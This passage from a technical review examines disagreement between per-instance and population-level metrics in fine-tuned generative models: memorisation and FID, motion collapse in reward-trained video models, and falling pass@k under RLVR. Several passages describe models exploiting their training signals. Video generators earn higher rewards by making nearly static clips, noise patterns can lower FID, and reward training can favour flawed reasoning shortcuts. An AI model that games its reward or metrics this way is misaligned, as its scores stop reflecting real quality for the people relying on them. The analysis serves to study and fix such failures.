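FD-loss gives the generator only the mean and covariance of real features, so the generator has no individual images to copy at this stage of training. Ordinary fine-tuning does use individual images, and a model that reproduces its whole training set has an FID near 0 against that set. If the set consists of photographs, the outputs also score as high as real photographs on ImageReward, because each one is a copy of a real photograph.

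Comparing the outputs with held-out photographs may not help either. Two large random samples from the same source have nearly the same mean and covariance, so the copied photographs would score about as well as any real ones. FID against held-out data is useful mainly when the fine-tuning set is small or unusual, because the set's mean and covariance then differ from those of the held-out images. Otherwise the per-instance and population-level scores agree, and neither suggests overfitting.

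Researchers who train on small datasets now take into account that reproducing the reference images can improve FID. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary metric for this reason when evaluating models trained on 4,096 faces. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) notes the same problem with its embryo images and selects models on both FID and a measure of copying.

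Copying training images can worsen FID. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a model trained on CIFAR-10 images that included many duplicates of certain pictures. Of its 50,000 outputs, 16,605 were copies. FID was 26.46 for all the outputs but 4.70 without the copies, close to the 3.90 of a control model. The copies worsened FID because the model repeated a few pictures many times, which reduced variety. FID would not have revealed the copying if the model had copied its whole training set evenly.

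### Measures built to detect copying

Three earlier papers introduced measures for this purpose. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) compares how far generated samples and held-out real samples are from their nearest training examples. If the generated samples are systematically closer, the model is probably copying. The test makes this comparison separately in different regions of the data and combines the results into a statistic, $C_T$, which is strongly negative when a model copies.

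*How Faithful Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) judges each sample separately, counting it as inauthentic if it is closer to its nearest training example than that example is to any other training example. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) centres a bell curve on each generated sample, chooses the widths that best fit the training data, and then calculates the likelihood of held-out data under these curves. A copy sits exactly on a training example, so its best-fitting curve is very narrow and gives held-out data little probability.

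*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) includes $C_T$ in a study of exact tests for memorisation. Researchers drew 500 samples from each image model and compared them with training and held-out images from CIFAR-10. Models trained on 100 or 200 images had stored their entire training sets. With 500 training images, a fifth of the samples were copies, and with 1,000 the copying stopped.

Some tests also rejected models that copied nothing. The paper considers those rejections correct, because an overfitted model's outputs depend on which images it trained on, even if it reproduces none of them. A test that compares distances can therefore detect overfitting without showing that any particular image has leaked. The held-out images need to come from the same random split as the training images, or a difference between the two sources could look like memorisation.

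*Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) similarly compares distances for generated handwritten digits and finds them no closer to training images than to held-out ones. The paper cautions that this comparison could miss rare copies if they look equally close to held-out digits in Inception features, so it also searches for pixel-level duplicates and finds none.

Other current measures test for individual copies of training images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* counts a sample as memorised if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule can fail if the training set contains duplicates, because a copy of a duplicated image is equally close to both duplicates. Models memorise duplicated images most readily, so evaluators would need to remove duplicates before applying the rule.

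SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied images, compares the features of two pictures and is less sensitive to small changes in pixels than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. *Broken Memories* (2026) uses it alongside FID to evaluate ways of reducing memorisation. The embryo study treats a similarity above 0.85 as possible copying, and found no sign that its models had memorised their training data. But it checked only 50 pictures for each model and setting. If one output in a hundred were a copy, a sample of 50 would contain no copies about 60 per cent of the time.

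### When does a rising validation loss mean overfitting?

The traditional sign of overfitting is a validation loss that starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan, 2026) reports this in a diffusion model trained from scratch on microscope images of plankton. Validation loss reached its minimum near epoch 100 of 250 and then rose slowly. FID kept improving throughout, even though it was computed against the validation images.

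To test the model's internal features, they also trained a simple classifier on them to identify 70 kinds of plankton. Accuracy was 92.4 per cent at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and 88.1 per cent at a later checkpoint with a better FID. They attribute the contradiction to memorisation, because the training and validation images are so alike that a model can memorise the training images and still improve its FID against the validation images.

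This is plausible given how a diffusion model works. Its validation loss measures how well it removes noise from pictures it has not trained on. A model that had memorised its training set would tend to turn a noisy new picture into the most similar training picture, which would raise the loss. Starting from pure noise, the same model would produce a good plankton image, so FID would not get worse. The evidence for memorisation is still indirect, because a rising loss and poorer features don't show that any output was a copy.

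Validation loss can also rise while a model becomes more useful. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning a language model on example answers written by people and then training it with reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that validation loss rose after one epoch of fine-tuning, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned for 16 epochs.

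The loss of a language model depends on the probability it assigns to the exact words in the held-out answers. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, which people write equally often. Early in training, the model assigns each a probability of 40 per cent and produces a bad answer the rest of the time. Its average loss is $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92. Later, it produces one good answer 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. Its average loss rises to 1.52, even though its share of good answers rises from 80 to 100 per cent.

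In this example the model has lost variety. Validation loss behaves like a population-level metric here because it measures how well the model's distribution covers the answers people give. The InstructGPT result may therefore be the usual disagreement, in which the average output improves but the fit to the reference gets worse. We can't tell from human ratings of single answers whether the answers also became less varied.

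If overfitting means fitting the training examples at the expense of unseen ones, the plankton model is the clearest case, because it got worse both at its own task and at classification on pictures it had not trained on. InstructGPT overfitted in a narrower sense, because it got worse at predicting how people would word their answers even as it got better at giving answers people liked. A model that lowers FID with a pattern of visible noise has exploited a weakness in the metric rather than overfitted its training images, and measuring FID against a fresh set of real photographs would not reveal this.

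## What does the disagreement look like in video models?

In video models, the best-documented failure of post-training is a loss of motion, where the reward rises while the clips become almost still. The usual measure of motion is VBench's Dynamic Degree, the percentage of clips classed as moving rather than still. VBench classes each clip using a network called RAFT, which estimates optical flow, or how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next.

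VBench scores movement clip by clip, so when Dynamic Degree falls while the reward rises, two per-instance metrics disagree. A fall to nearly zero shows that the output has narrowed in one attribute, because a model that made both moving and still clips now makes almost only still ones. But Dynamic Degree doesn't measure variety. A score of 100 would mean that every clip moves, which is as narrow as a score of 0, and neither score shows whether the subjects or styles still vary.

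### Rewards that favour still clips

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small text-to-video model Wan2.1-1.3B on three mixtures of rewards. Their method weights the model's ordinary training loss by each clip's reward and, by default, does not penalise moving away from the original model. The first mixture used only VideoAlign, a reward model that scores text alignment, visual quality and motion quality. The second replaced the visual-quality score with HPSv3, a model of human preference. The third added an explicit reward for movement.

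| Model | VBench overall | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 76.02 | 54.17 |
| Original, with guidance | 83.10 | 65.28 |
| Trained on VideoAlign | 71.04 | 2.78 |
| Trained on VideoAlign and HPSv3 | 80.39 | 5.56 |
| Trained on VideoAlign, HPSv3 and movement | 84.13 | 75.00 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 72 clips. If that is the size, 39 clips moved before training, 2 after training on VideoAlign, and 4 after training on VideoAlign and HPSv3, so the difference between the two trained models is negligible.

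Training on VideoAlign alone also lowered the overall score, which would have warned an evaluator that something was wrong. Training on a mixture of VideoAlign and HPSv3 gave a more misleading result. The model scored more than four points higher overall than the original when both ran without guidance, even though almost nothing in its videos moved. It did not beat the original run with guidance. VBench gives Dynamic Degree half the weight of the other quality dimensions, so a fall from 54.17 to 5.56 takes only about three points off the overall score. Motionless clips can make up some of that loss on VBench's other temporal dimensions.

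The movement reward measures the optical flow that RAFT estimates in the fastest 5 per cent of pixels, and it stops increasing above a threshold. Dynamic Degree also uses RAFT, so its rise to 75.00 partly reflects training on a signal similar to the one it measures. Other scores suggest that the new movement isn't just jitter. VBench's motion smoothness hardly changed (98.48 before and 98.44 after), though its flicker score, where higher is steadier, fell from 98.95 to 97.25.

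Rewarding movement increased it with only some training methods. Choi and colleagues also trained SkyReels, a model that animates a given picture, using a variant of the movement reward that penalises excessive motion. Their own method raised Dynamic Degree from 64.63 to 72.36, while DiffusionNFT and RAM, trained on the same rewards, lowered it to 47.56 and 51.22 respectively.

### Motion collapse and its cost in reward

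Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, call the mismatch between rising rewards and declining movement "motion collapse". They trained Wan2.1-1.3B with HPSv3 as the only reward, scoring each frame separately and averaging the top 30 per cent of scores. This reward gives no credit for movement, so if movement makes even the best frames slightly worse, training favours still clips.

| Model | HPSv3 | Dynamic Degree |
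|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.70 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 |
| GraftOOD, main setting | 7.32 | 44.41 |
| GraftOOD, lighter examples in more groups | 7.13 | 46.76 |

Among the three existing methods, those with higher rewards produced clips with less movement. Scores from other reward models didn't show the problem. The VisionReward score, which Fu and colleagues did not use in training, rose from 1.26 for the original model to 5.11 for FlowAWR. VideoAlign's motion-quality score also rose, from −0.34 to 0.47. When the researchers trained on that score directly, Dynamic Degree fell again. A reward for "motion quality" may mostly penalise bad movement, which a still clip doesn't have.

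GraftOOD builds on FlowAWR, which generates a group of eight clips for each prompt and trains on their relative rewards. In a sixth of these groups, GraftOOD replaces four of the model's own clips with clips from stronger generators, such as Kling and Seedance, and trains the model to imitate them. The replacements make up about 8 per cent of the training clips, but they raised Dynamic Degree from 4.86 to 44.41. HPSv3 fell from 8.10 to 7.32, and VisionReward hardly changed (5.08).

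GraftOOD and DiffusionNFT have almost equal HPSv3 scores, 7.32 and 7.23, so comparing them comes close to a matched comparison. Three times as many of GraftOOD's clips move. With one example per group in half of the groups, GraftOOD kept about 70 per cent of FlowAWR's gain in HPSv3 and nearly all of the original model's movement, so most of the gain in reward did not require still clips. However, the model may have learned more than movement from the examples, because Fu and colleagues chose many of them for their high HPSv3 scores.

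A higher Dynamic Degree doesn't always mean better movement either. Fu and colleagues added the same examples to Flash-GRPO and got the highest Dynamic Degree of any of their models, 58.26, but in one of its clips a character playing basketball deformed. RAFT counts a change in body shape as motion. Flicker can also inflate a movement score. When the developers of a 14-billion-parameter video generator weighted their distillation loss by VideoAlign's motion-quality score, measured movement rose from 6 to 10 on a ten-point scale, but the videos flickered severely and the total score fell from 6.34 to 6.23. The developers dropped the reward.

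Fu and colleagues also added a RAFT-based movement reward to HPSv3. This slowed the loss of motion but didn't prevent it, whereas Choi and colleagues' movement reward raised Dynamic Degree above its starting point. The two groups used different training methods and reward mixtures, so it's unclear which difference explains the different results.

### Does the rest of the output narrow too?

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, provide some evidence that it can. They trained Wan2.1-1.3B on a reward model that scores the generator's compressed, partly noisy representation of a video, which avoids the cost of decoding it into frames. With the reward model frozen and nothing to restrain the generator, the videos blurred within about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. Adding the ordinary training loss on real videos as a restraint slowed the damage:

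| Training step | Reward | Dynamic Degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 96.35 | 67.91 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 97.04 | 67.07 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 97.59 | 64.23 | 0.74 |

Spread directly measures how closely the outputs cluster, by comparing the distances from generated clips to their ten nearest generated neighbours with the same distances among real clips. It fell by more than a third. Nearly all of that fall came in the first 500 steps, while most of the fall in Dynamic Degree came later, so spread didn't track the loss of motion.

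There are two reasons for caution. The reward model takes its features from inside the generator, so training changes the features along with the videos. Dividing by the distances among real clips corrects for some of this. The rise in reward is also less certain than the three checkpoints suggest, because Su and colleagues report no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates of restrained training.

Their remedy, CoRe, keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips, on preferred real videos, and on poor real videos, including static ones. Retraining alone was not enough. In two runs, Dynamic Degree rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20, while subject consistency and smoothness improved as the videos became nearly static.

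Dynamic Degree fell to 56.9 when the generator's objective was to reach a fixed score, but stayed at 69.4 when the objective was only to score as well as a real video for the same prompt. Pulling the generated clip's features towards those of that real video added another 12 to 15 points. Su and colleagues explain that the generator copies the real video's camera and object motion, so the missing movement came from outside examples, as in GraftOOD.

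The exact size of CoRe's improvement over the frozen reward model is uncertain because the paper reports different figures for both. The main results give CoRe a Dynamic Degree of 86.72, but the detailed list of runs gives 81.9 and 84.7 for the two versions with the full objective. For the frozen reward model at step 500, the paper gives 54.17, 67.06 and 68.1 in different places. CoRe still clearly avoided the near-total loss of motion in the other retrained runs.

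### Could FVD detect the loss of motion?

Choi et al., Fu et al. and Su et al. all evaluate with VBench, and most also use reward models, but none lists FVD among the metrics. The usual version of FVD may not be a reliable warning anyway, because it is more sensitive to how single frames look than to some changes over time.

Lee and Kim describe a 2024 experiment in which Ge and colleagues made two damaged versions of real videos. One had the same distortion in every frame, while the other had a new distortion of matched severity in each frame, which also made the video flicker. FVD with I3D features barely penalised the added flicker. Ge and colleagues proposed replacing I3D with VideoMAE-v2, a video encoder trained without labels, and found that this made FVD more sensitive to flicker.

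Lee and Kim used their directional decomposition to explain the difference. They compared real videos with the steadily distorted ones to find directions in feature space that respond to appearance, and compared the steadily distorted videos with the flickering ones to find directions that respond to flicker. They then measured how much of the distance between real and flickering videos lay along each group of directions. To avoid testing the directions on the same distortions that had defined them, they derived the directions from distortions at other levels of severity. The appearance directions accounted for more of the distance with I3D, while the flicker directions accounted for more with VideoMAE-v2.

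These experiments don't show how FVD would respond to still clips, because flicker adds change between frames and motion collapse removes it. I3D was trained to recognise actions, so its features presumably reflect some movement, but better-looking frames could still hide a loss of motion.

Suppose FVD used two independent features, one for the appearance of the frames and one that is 1 for a moving clip and 0 for a still clip. All the reference clips move. Before training, the model's mean appearance differs from the reference by 1, with the same spread, and 54 per cent of its clips move. Appearance contributes 1 to the Fréchet distance and movement contributes 0.46. After training, the appearance gap has halved, so it contributes 0.25, but only 3 per cent of the clips move, so movement contributes 0.97. The total falls from 1.46 to 1.22, which counts as an improvement in FVD.

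If the reference is the original model's clips, FVD would rise, but partly because the frames have improved. FVD could detect motion collapse if its features respond strongly enough to movement, and VideoMAE-v2 features look more promising for this than I3D features. Dynamic Degree is a more direct test, and it doesn't depend on whether the frames have improved.

### Variety between clips after distillation

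A model can also lose variety between clips while each clip remains good. Chen and colleagues measured this for Data-Forcing Distillation, their method for restoring modes that a distilled video model has dropped. They distilled Wan2.1-1.3B into four-step students and generated eight clips for each of 140 prompts.

Visual variety is measured as the mean pairwise distance between clips for the same prompt, using CLIP or DINO features averaged over 16 frames from each clip. A second measure estimates the camera's path in each clip and compares how far apart the paths and their endpoints are. DMD2 is the distillation method described earlier, and DP-DMD is a version designed to preserve diversity.

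| Model | VBench average | CLIP variety | DINO variety | Distance between camera endpoints | Distance between camera paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.899 | 0.178 | 0.301 | 30.6 | 26.7 |
| DMD2 | 0.901 | 0.120 | 0.190 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| DP-DMD | 0.903 | 0.126 | 0.197 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Data-Forcing Distillation | 0.906 | 0.128 | 0.205 | 18.5 | 19.3 |

DMD2 kept the teacher's average quality but lost about a third of its visual variety and most of its camera variety, so the per-instance and set-level metrics disagree. Chen and colleagues compared clips for the same prompt, which makes their result much more direct evidence of lost variety than a fall in Dynamic Degree.

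Data-Forcing Distillation starts from a student already trained with DMD2. In about half of the updates, the teacher evaluates a video from the training set instead of the student's own clip. After only 100 steps of this training, the student had recovered about two thirds of the lost distance between camera paths and 44 per cent of the lost distance between endpoints, but only about 14 per cent of the lost visual variety on either encoder. The "restoring diversity" in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to camera movement.

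The training videos, which Chen and colleagues call real data, came from a larger version of Wan with 14 billion parameters. The researchers also picked them by hand for quality and variety. That may help explain how the student's VBench average could exceed its teacher's.

The VBench average covers subject and background consistency, flicker, smoothness and aesthetic quality, but not Dynamic Degree, so a lack of movement doesn't lower it. Chen and colleagues report Dynamic Degree only for versions of their own method, where it ranged from 0.38 to 0.56 as a fraction of clips, so it is unclear how much movement any student lost relative to the teacher. But they note that a two-step student, distilled from another video model, sometimes produced almost static videos.

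Less movement could also account for part of the loss in camera variety. If every camera path kept its shape but shrank to half its length, the distances between paths and between endpoints would halve, even though the cameras would still move in as many different directions. Chen and colleagues define a measure of how far each camera travels, which could separate the two explanations, but their main results don't include it.

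## Why does pass@1 rise while pass@k falls in language models?

In language models that solve mathematics or programming problems, the disagreement usually appears as a rise in pass@1 and a fall in pass@k. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_x)^k$. Averaging over $N$ problems gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big].$$

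Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 20 per cent of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other four.

| $k$ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.600 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.600 |

The trained model is better with up to four attempts per problem ($k \le 4$) and worse with five or more, because extra attempts don't help on the four problems it can no longer solve.

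At large $k$, pass@k depends mainly on how many problems have a success rate near zero. Lowering a problem's success rate from 90 to 80 per cent barely changes its pass@32, but lowering it from 5 per cent to zero reduces its pass@32 from 0.81 to 0.

Evaluators don't know $p_x$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and use the estimator that Wang and colleagues adopted for images. Putting $c/n$ into the formula instead would give too low a result on average, because pass@k rises steeply at small $p_x$ and then flattens. With one correct answer out of eight, the formula gives a pass@4 of 0.41. The estimator gives 0.50, which is the chance that four answers picked from the eight include the correct one.

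### The same crossing in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared published models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to their base models, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In RLVR, a program checks each final answer and the model gets a reward only if the answer is correct. The trained models led at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k=128$. Programming problems and questions about images gave similar results.

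They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on olympiad problems, using GRPO. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On test problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Yue and colleagues describe the decline as consistent, but in their comparison of six training algorithms, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the original model on the same test problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set.

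The trained models' less random sampling explains only part of the decline in pass@k. Pass@k improved slightly when their sampling temperature was high enough to make their outputs as unpredictable as the original model's, but it stayed below the original's. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls even when training uses no reward. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. For Gemma, the researchers also measured variety directly by sampling 100 solutions to each test problem. The numbers of different final answers and different sequences of arithmetic operations both fell,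 and the texts became more alike in meaning.

Dang and colleagues connect this to the spread of success rates across problems. If a model settles on one answer to each problem, its success rate goes towards 1 where that answer is right and towards 0 where it is wrong. They prove that for $k \geq 2$

$$\text{pass@}k \;\leq\; 1 - \Big(\big(1-\bar p\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_x)\Big)^{k/2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average success rate. A wider spread therefore lowers the ceiling on pass@k even if the average stays the same. For the trained model in the ten-problem example, the bound is exact at $k=2$ (0.594) but nearly useless at $k=32$, where it allows almost 1 and the true value is 0.60. It explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

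Their remedy is to average the weights of the final model with those of a checkpoint saved after the first epoch:

$$w = \tfrac12\, w_{\text{early}} + \tfrac12\, w_{\text{late}}.$$

The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Raising the sampling temperature also increased pass@k, but it lowered pass@1 and never raised pass@k to the level of the final averaged model. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data. In a larger test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a general set of reasoning examples, pass@k grew more slowly instead of falling, and averaging still improved both metrics.

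### Training on problems the model can already solve

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines which problems training still changes to explain why pass@k keeps falling after pass@1 has nearly stopped rising. The formula for pass@k implies that a small increase in a problem's success rate, $p_x$, raises its pass@k by $k(1-p_x)^{k-1}$ times as much. At $k=256$, this factor is 256 for a problem the model never solves and about $4\times10^{-13}$ for one it solves an eighth of the time.

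RLVR often samples only eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and at that rate pass@256 is within $10^{-14}$ of 1. The true rate could be lower, but if all rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 would still be about 0.999. Pass@256 therefore has much room to improve only on problems where none of the eight answers is correct. Chen and colleagues call updates on the other problems "overtraining", because they can make success more reliable but can't noticeably increase the number of problems the model can solve.

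Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs. Problems the model got right in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16.0 per cent of the training weight at first and 64.3 per cent by the end. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 per cent, but pass@1 on a separate test set stayed at about 72 per cent. On two harder test sets, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

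This explains the lack of gains better than it explains the losses. Further training on a solved problem makes the model more likely to solve it, so it can't lower pass@256 on that problem. Dang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting without a KL penalty, that reinforcement learning eventually settles on one of several equally good answers, but pass@k on that problem would still be 1.

The losses must therefore occur on other problems. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so strengthening an approach to one problem may displace the approach that another needs. Chen and colleagues show that the losses accompany overtraining, but they don't trace how an update on one problem harms performance on another.

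### Are the abilities lost or only rarely used?

Pass@k can't distinguish a solution the model has forgotten from one it could still carry out but almost never begins. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, so they could measure coverage directly as the share of a puzzle's distinct solutions that appear in 320 attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

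| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage fell by 67 per cent between steps 50 and 275. The original model had even lower coverage, but fewer than 3 per cent of its answers followed the required format, so that figure does not reliably show what it could solve. In a second series of models, trained by other developers with GRPO, coverage fell by 43 per cent between the early and late checkpoints.

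Pass@k did not reflect part of this loss. On the 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. Pass@k over all 320 attempts would not have changed on these puzzles, because the model found at least one solution to each at both steps.

Zhou and Li then gave the model only the first number and operator of a solution (for instance, 4 and a multiplication sign) and left it to finish the arithmetic. At step 275, the model completed a correct solution with the chosen opening in 1.8 per cent of attempts when it had to find the opening itself, and in 21.2 per cent when the opening was supplied.

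Part of that rise is automatic, since an attempt with the supplied opening can't start in the wrong place. The neutral wording that Zhou and Li put before the opening also seems to have hindered the model. With that wording and no opening, it found a solution of any kind in only 6.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 28.5 per cent under its usual prompt. Supplying the opening had a much smaller effect on the GRPO model, where the rate rose from 10.4 to 18.8 per cent.

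Two other comparisons avoid some of these problems. When the PPO model was given the opening, its completion rate rose from 11.3 per cent at step 50 to 21.2 per cent at step 275, so it had become better at the remaining arithmetic. Zhou and Li also found 28 cases in which the model had used an opening at step 50 but not in any of 320 attempts at step 275. Given those openings, it completed a solution 47.5 per cent of the time at step 50 and 52.9 per cent at step 275, which is no clear change.

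The probabilities of individual tokens also support this. Zhou and Li took a fixed set of valid solutions and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them at steps 25 and 275. The average token before the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less likely, while the average token after it became only about a quarter less likely.

In Countdown, the model mostly kept the ability to finish these solutions but stopped starting them. A user who only samples answers could hardly distinguish this from losing the ability to finish them. At step 275, the model failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 33 puzzles it had solved at step 50. But when Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into those failed attempts, the model completed 17.6 per cent of them, about four times the rate they calculated from the possible continuations.

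On ordinary mathematics problems, much more work remains after the first calculation. Zhou and Li took first calculations that an original Qwen model had used but its RLVR version had not, and gave them to the RLVR version. It then reached a correct answer 85 per cent of the time on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 71 per cent on MATH500. The test is weaker here because a model can abandon the supplied first step and still reach the answer by its preferred method.

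### Is pass@k a boundary of ability?

Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large $k$ as the limit of what a model can solve. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On AIME24, which has 30 competition problems, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 over repeated attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. The original model also assigned the trained model's solutions about as much probability as its own more typical solutions, although they checked only two problems.

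One objection to pass@k is that guessing can score well when $k$ is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.001 and a pass@1024 of 0.64. A model that guesses in varied ways could therefore have a higher pass@1024 than one that reasons well but repeats its mistakes.

Yue and colleagues have two good replies to the objection that the original model is only guessing. First, the crossing also occurs in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. Second, they read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, the original model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.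 The original model's output therefore includes valid solutions, but so few AIME problems aren't enough to determine how much guessing adds to the whole curve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR version. The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $k$ up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

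Their theory explains how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time and unsound reasoning 30 per cent, and the model uses each half the time. The average reward is 0.6, and sound attempts score 0.3 above that on average, while unsound ones score 0.3 below. GRPO strengthens whatever scores above average, so sound reasoning becomes more common. If a flawed shortcut gives the right answer more reliably than sound reasoning, training will favour the shortcut.

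The result was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. The result also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model that checked each solution several times. If the judge accepted some flawed solutions, this probably helped the original model more, because it produced more of them, so the real gap could be larger. But the judge also had to reject incomplete reasoning, and it may have rejected too many of the original model's solutions for leaving out steps. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, including on the most difficult problems, and tried three rules for combining repeated judgements. Their finding weakens the claim that RLVR adds nothing, but it covers one main pair of models and doesn't explain the crossing in programming.

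A model may also learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others. Chen and colleagues tracked 265 test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. By epoch 2, the model had solved 70 of them at least once. Pass@256 doesn't show such gains if the model loses more problems than it gains. By epoch 20, the model had lost 152 of the 711 problems it could solve at the start.

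The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. One success in 256 attempts after none in the previous 256 could easily be luck, and 43 of the 70 newly solved problems had only one success, while three had five or more. At the end of training, 38 of the 265 problems counted as solved, and again only three had five or more successes. By contrast, 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct answers before training. Some of the gains were probably real, since 68 problems counted as newly solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but they don't come close to offsetting the losses.

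In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult test sets, which they take as evidence that RLVR can extend what a model can solve. However, a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will still give eight wrong answers in a row 66 per cent of the time, so the model could already solve many of these problems occasionally. Since every sampled answer was wrong, the training could only make those answers less likely, which may have raised pass@256 by spreading the model's attempts over more alternatives.

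### Raising both numbers

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual reverse KL penalty with measures that penalise omissions, such as the forward KL. Its method, DPH-RL, samples answers from the original model before training and penalises the new model if it no longer gives them enough probability. The paper compares this to rehearsal, in which the model keeps practising what it knew. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, DPH-RL improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO and reduced forgetting on other tasks. An earlier version of the paper, which covers Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, reports that pass@k still fell relative to the original model, but by less than with GRPO.

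Li and colleagues argue that the reverse KL actively narrows the model. Yue and colleagues found low pass@128 with a KL penalty, which is consistent with this, but GX-Chen and colleagues' argument still applies that a flexible model could keep every mode at the optimum. DPH-RL could work simply because it gives the model answers it has stopped sampling. Real videos similarly helped Chen, Liu and colleagues restore camera movement in distilled video models.

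Chen and colleagues' remedy for overtraining is Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each training problem by how many of the eight samples are correct. Problems with no correct answers get the most weight, those with one to three get less, and the rest get none. They add BBG to W-RF, an existing method that reduces the weight of correct answers relative to wrong ones. Each table cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in per cent.

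| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
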